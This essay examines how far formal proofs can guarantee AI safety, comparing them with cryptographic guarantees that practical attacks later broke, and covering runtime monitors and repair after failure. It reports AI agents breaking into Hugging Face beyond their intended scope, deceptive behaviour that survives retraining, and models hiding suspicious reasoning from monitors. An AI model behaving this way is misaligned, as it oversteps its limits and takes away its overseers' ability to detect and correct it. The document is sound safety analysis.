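Researchers disagree about how much proofs about AI could cover. In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that people can control very powerful AI systems only by requiring proofs of safety. Andrew Dickson replies in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the most serious threats are too complex to model. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, so calculations about the physical world give estimates, not guarantees. Proving that a piece of DNA is harmless, for example, might require simulating entire human bodies. A commenter on the article objected that Dickson mainly attacked the most extreme claims and did not engage with the specific proposals of Dalrymple and colleagues, who developed Guaranteed Safe AI.

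In a related criticism, *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024), Hatfield-Dodds thinks some papers claim too much for formal verification, despite liking the method. Hatfield-Dodds maintains a testing tool that about a million developers use. Even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. A proof about a world model avoids this problem, but someone must then show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather ask directly what could go wrong and why.

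Omohundro answers the DNA example by narrowing the specification. A synthesis machine only has to refuse any sequence that a safety board has not approved and digitally signed. Experts would still have to judge which sequences are dangerous, while the proof would cover the machine's refusal of unsigned ones.

Omohundro wants to address attacks that exploit hardware by extending the models down to the physics. A formal model of a memory chip's electrical behaviour could identify every pattern of reads that allows a Rowhammer attack, and a program could then rewrite other software to avoid those patterns. Critics reply that engineers rarely derive one level of a system from the level below, and instead usually take measurements at the level they are working on, which may miss something. Belaïd and colleagues' tests of masking support the critics, since no relevant proof guaranteed any security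 on a real microcontroller.

Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, argues that a model can be useful without being exact, as long as it errs on the side of caution. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, one could check its proteins and reject the virus if any of them might help it enter a human cell. This would also rule out some useful gene therapies.

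Ammann would also check the model while the system runs. A monitor compares the model's predictions with what happens, and if they diverge, a simpler backup system takes over. Developers then only have to prove that the main system will stay within reach of the backup for the next few steps. Someone with a real guarantee may still need a monitor, contrary to one critic's objection, because every guarantee in the table was conditional and a monitor can check whether the conditions still hold.

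A cautious model allows for uncertainty about the things it includes, but not for a mechanism that nobody thought to include. The virus test, for example, would fail if a virus could cause harm without entering cells in the expected way. Likewise, a monitor detects only changes in what it measures. It could easily notice the millions of broken connections that Lucky Thirteen needs, but in the Terrapin attack on SSH the counters matched and neither side saw anything wrong. Ammann expects the approach to suit well-understood systems such as electricity grids, and does not recommend it for chatbots.

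Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, claims more modestly that if a proof shows that a program matches its specification, any remaining failures must come from a wrong specification or a side channel. Dougherty treats verification as one layer of defence among several and wants to use it on the infrastructure around AI systems. For example, developers could verify SSH software, or build a "box" that runs an AI system's code only if the AI supplies a proof that the code meets a specification. Dougherty considers proofs about the networks themselves a dead end, because the most promising attempt worked only on toy networks and scaled too poorly to larger ones.

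This fits the cryptographic record best, as long as the proofs cover the entire program. The libcrux library had bugs in unverified code next to its verified code. Complete coverage will become more realistic as proofs become easier to produce. Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* reports that AI systems' success rate at proving that existing programs match their specifications rose from 68% to 96% in a year. When the AI also had to write the program, it succeeded in 27% to 82% of cases, depending on the programming language. As proofs get easier, wrong specifications will cause a larger share of the remaining failures.

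### Why a trained network is different

Programmers write cryptographic software to match a specification. If the software behaves differently, it has a bug, and someone can find and fix the faulty lines. But nobody derives a trained network from AIXI or a Bayesian reasoner. A network that underestimates the risk of a disaster has departed from the ideal reasoner in the theorem, but there is no faulty line to correct.

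The training data add to the difficulty. Hall and colleagues note that security engineers can usually separate a system's design from the private data it handles. But a neural network's behaviour depends on its training data, so a reviewer cannot assess it from the design alone.

A network may also have information about a rule without following it. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, quotes an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR, which found that one agent had described the attack as outside the intended scope. The agent still proposed to continue, because the task was impossible otherwise and other agents were doing the same. In ordinary software, by contrast, a correctly written check runs every time the program reaches it.

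Checking a network after training is hard too. Großmann cites a proof that verifying even simple properties of a common type of network is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. These worst-case results make it unlikely that a general procedure could certify every network a developer trains, but they do not rule out verifying a particular network.

The premise that networks differ more from their models is therefore well supported. It counts most against theorems that require a network to be an ideal agent, less against theorems that allow for measurable errors, and hardly at all against proofs about an AI system's outputs.

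Theorems about ideal agents can still suggest what to test, as Koblitz and Menezes say proofs do for cryptographers. Orseau and Armstrong's theorem about interruptions gave a correct prediction about the modified Rainbow network, although that network did not meet the theorem's conditions.

### Could anyone repair a failed guarantee?

Cryptography has relied heavily on repair. For each of the table's six guarantees about TLS with CBC, SSH, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, a practical attack came two to twelve years after the proof. During that time, users had less security than they believed. The field recovered because researchers found and published the attacks, the damage was limited, and suppliers could send out fixes.

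Developers can also repair many failures of AI systems by retraining the model, adding a filter or withdrawing the model from use. But retraining is less dependable than correcting a line of code. Großmann cites experiments by Evan Hubinger and colleagues in which deceptive behaviour survived several kinds of further training, including training designed to expose it. Bowen Baker and colleagues found that penalising a model for suspicious reasoning can teach it to hide that reasoning. A failure may therefore disappear from the tests while its cause remains. Cryptographic patches sometimes fail too, as when OpenSSL's fix for Lucky Thirteen created a new padding oracle, but reviewers could read the faulty code.

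The scale of use also matters. If a system makes a serious mistake once in a million requests and handles ten million requests a day, it will make about ten such mistakes a day. Großmann adds that a single failure could spread if AI systems copy themselves or influence one another, and concludes that safety has to be a continuing process of monitoring and adaptation, not something developers can prove once.

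Continuing adaptation works only if people can still intervene after a failure. An AI system that stopped people from correcting it, or caused irreversible harm, would leave no chance to improve the model and try again. A proof in advance would be most valuable in this situation. But in cryptography the first proof often left something out, and researchers found the omission only by attacking the deployed system. Developers can rely less on a first proof by starting with uses where mistakes do little harm, and by making sure they can shut the system down whatever the network does.
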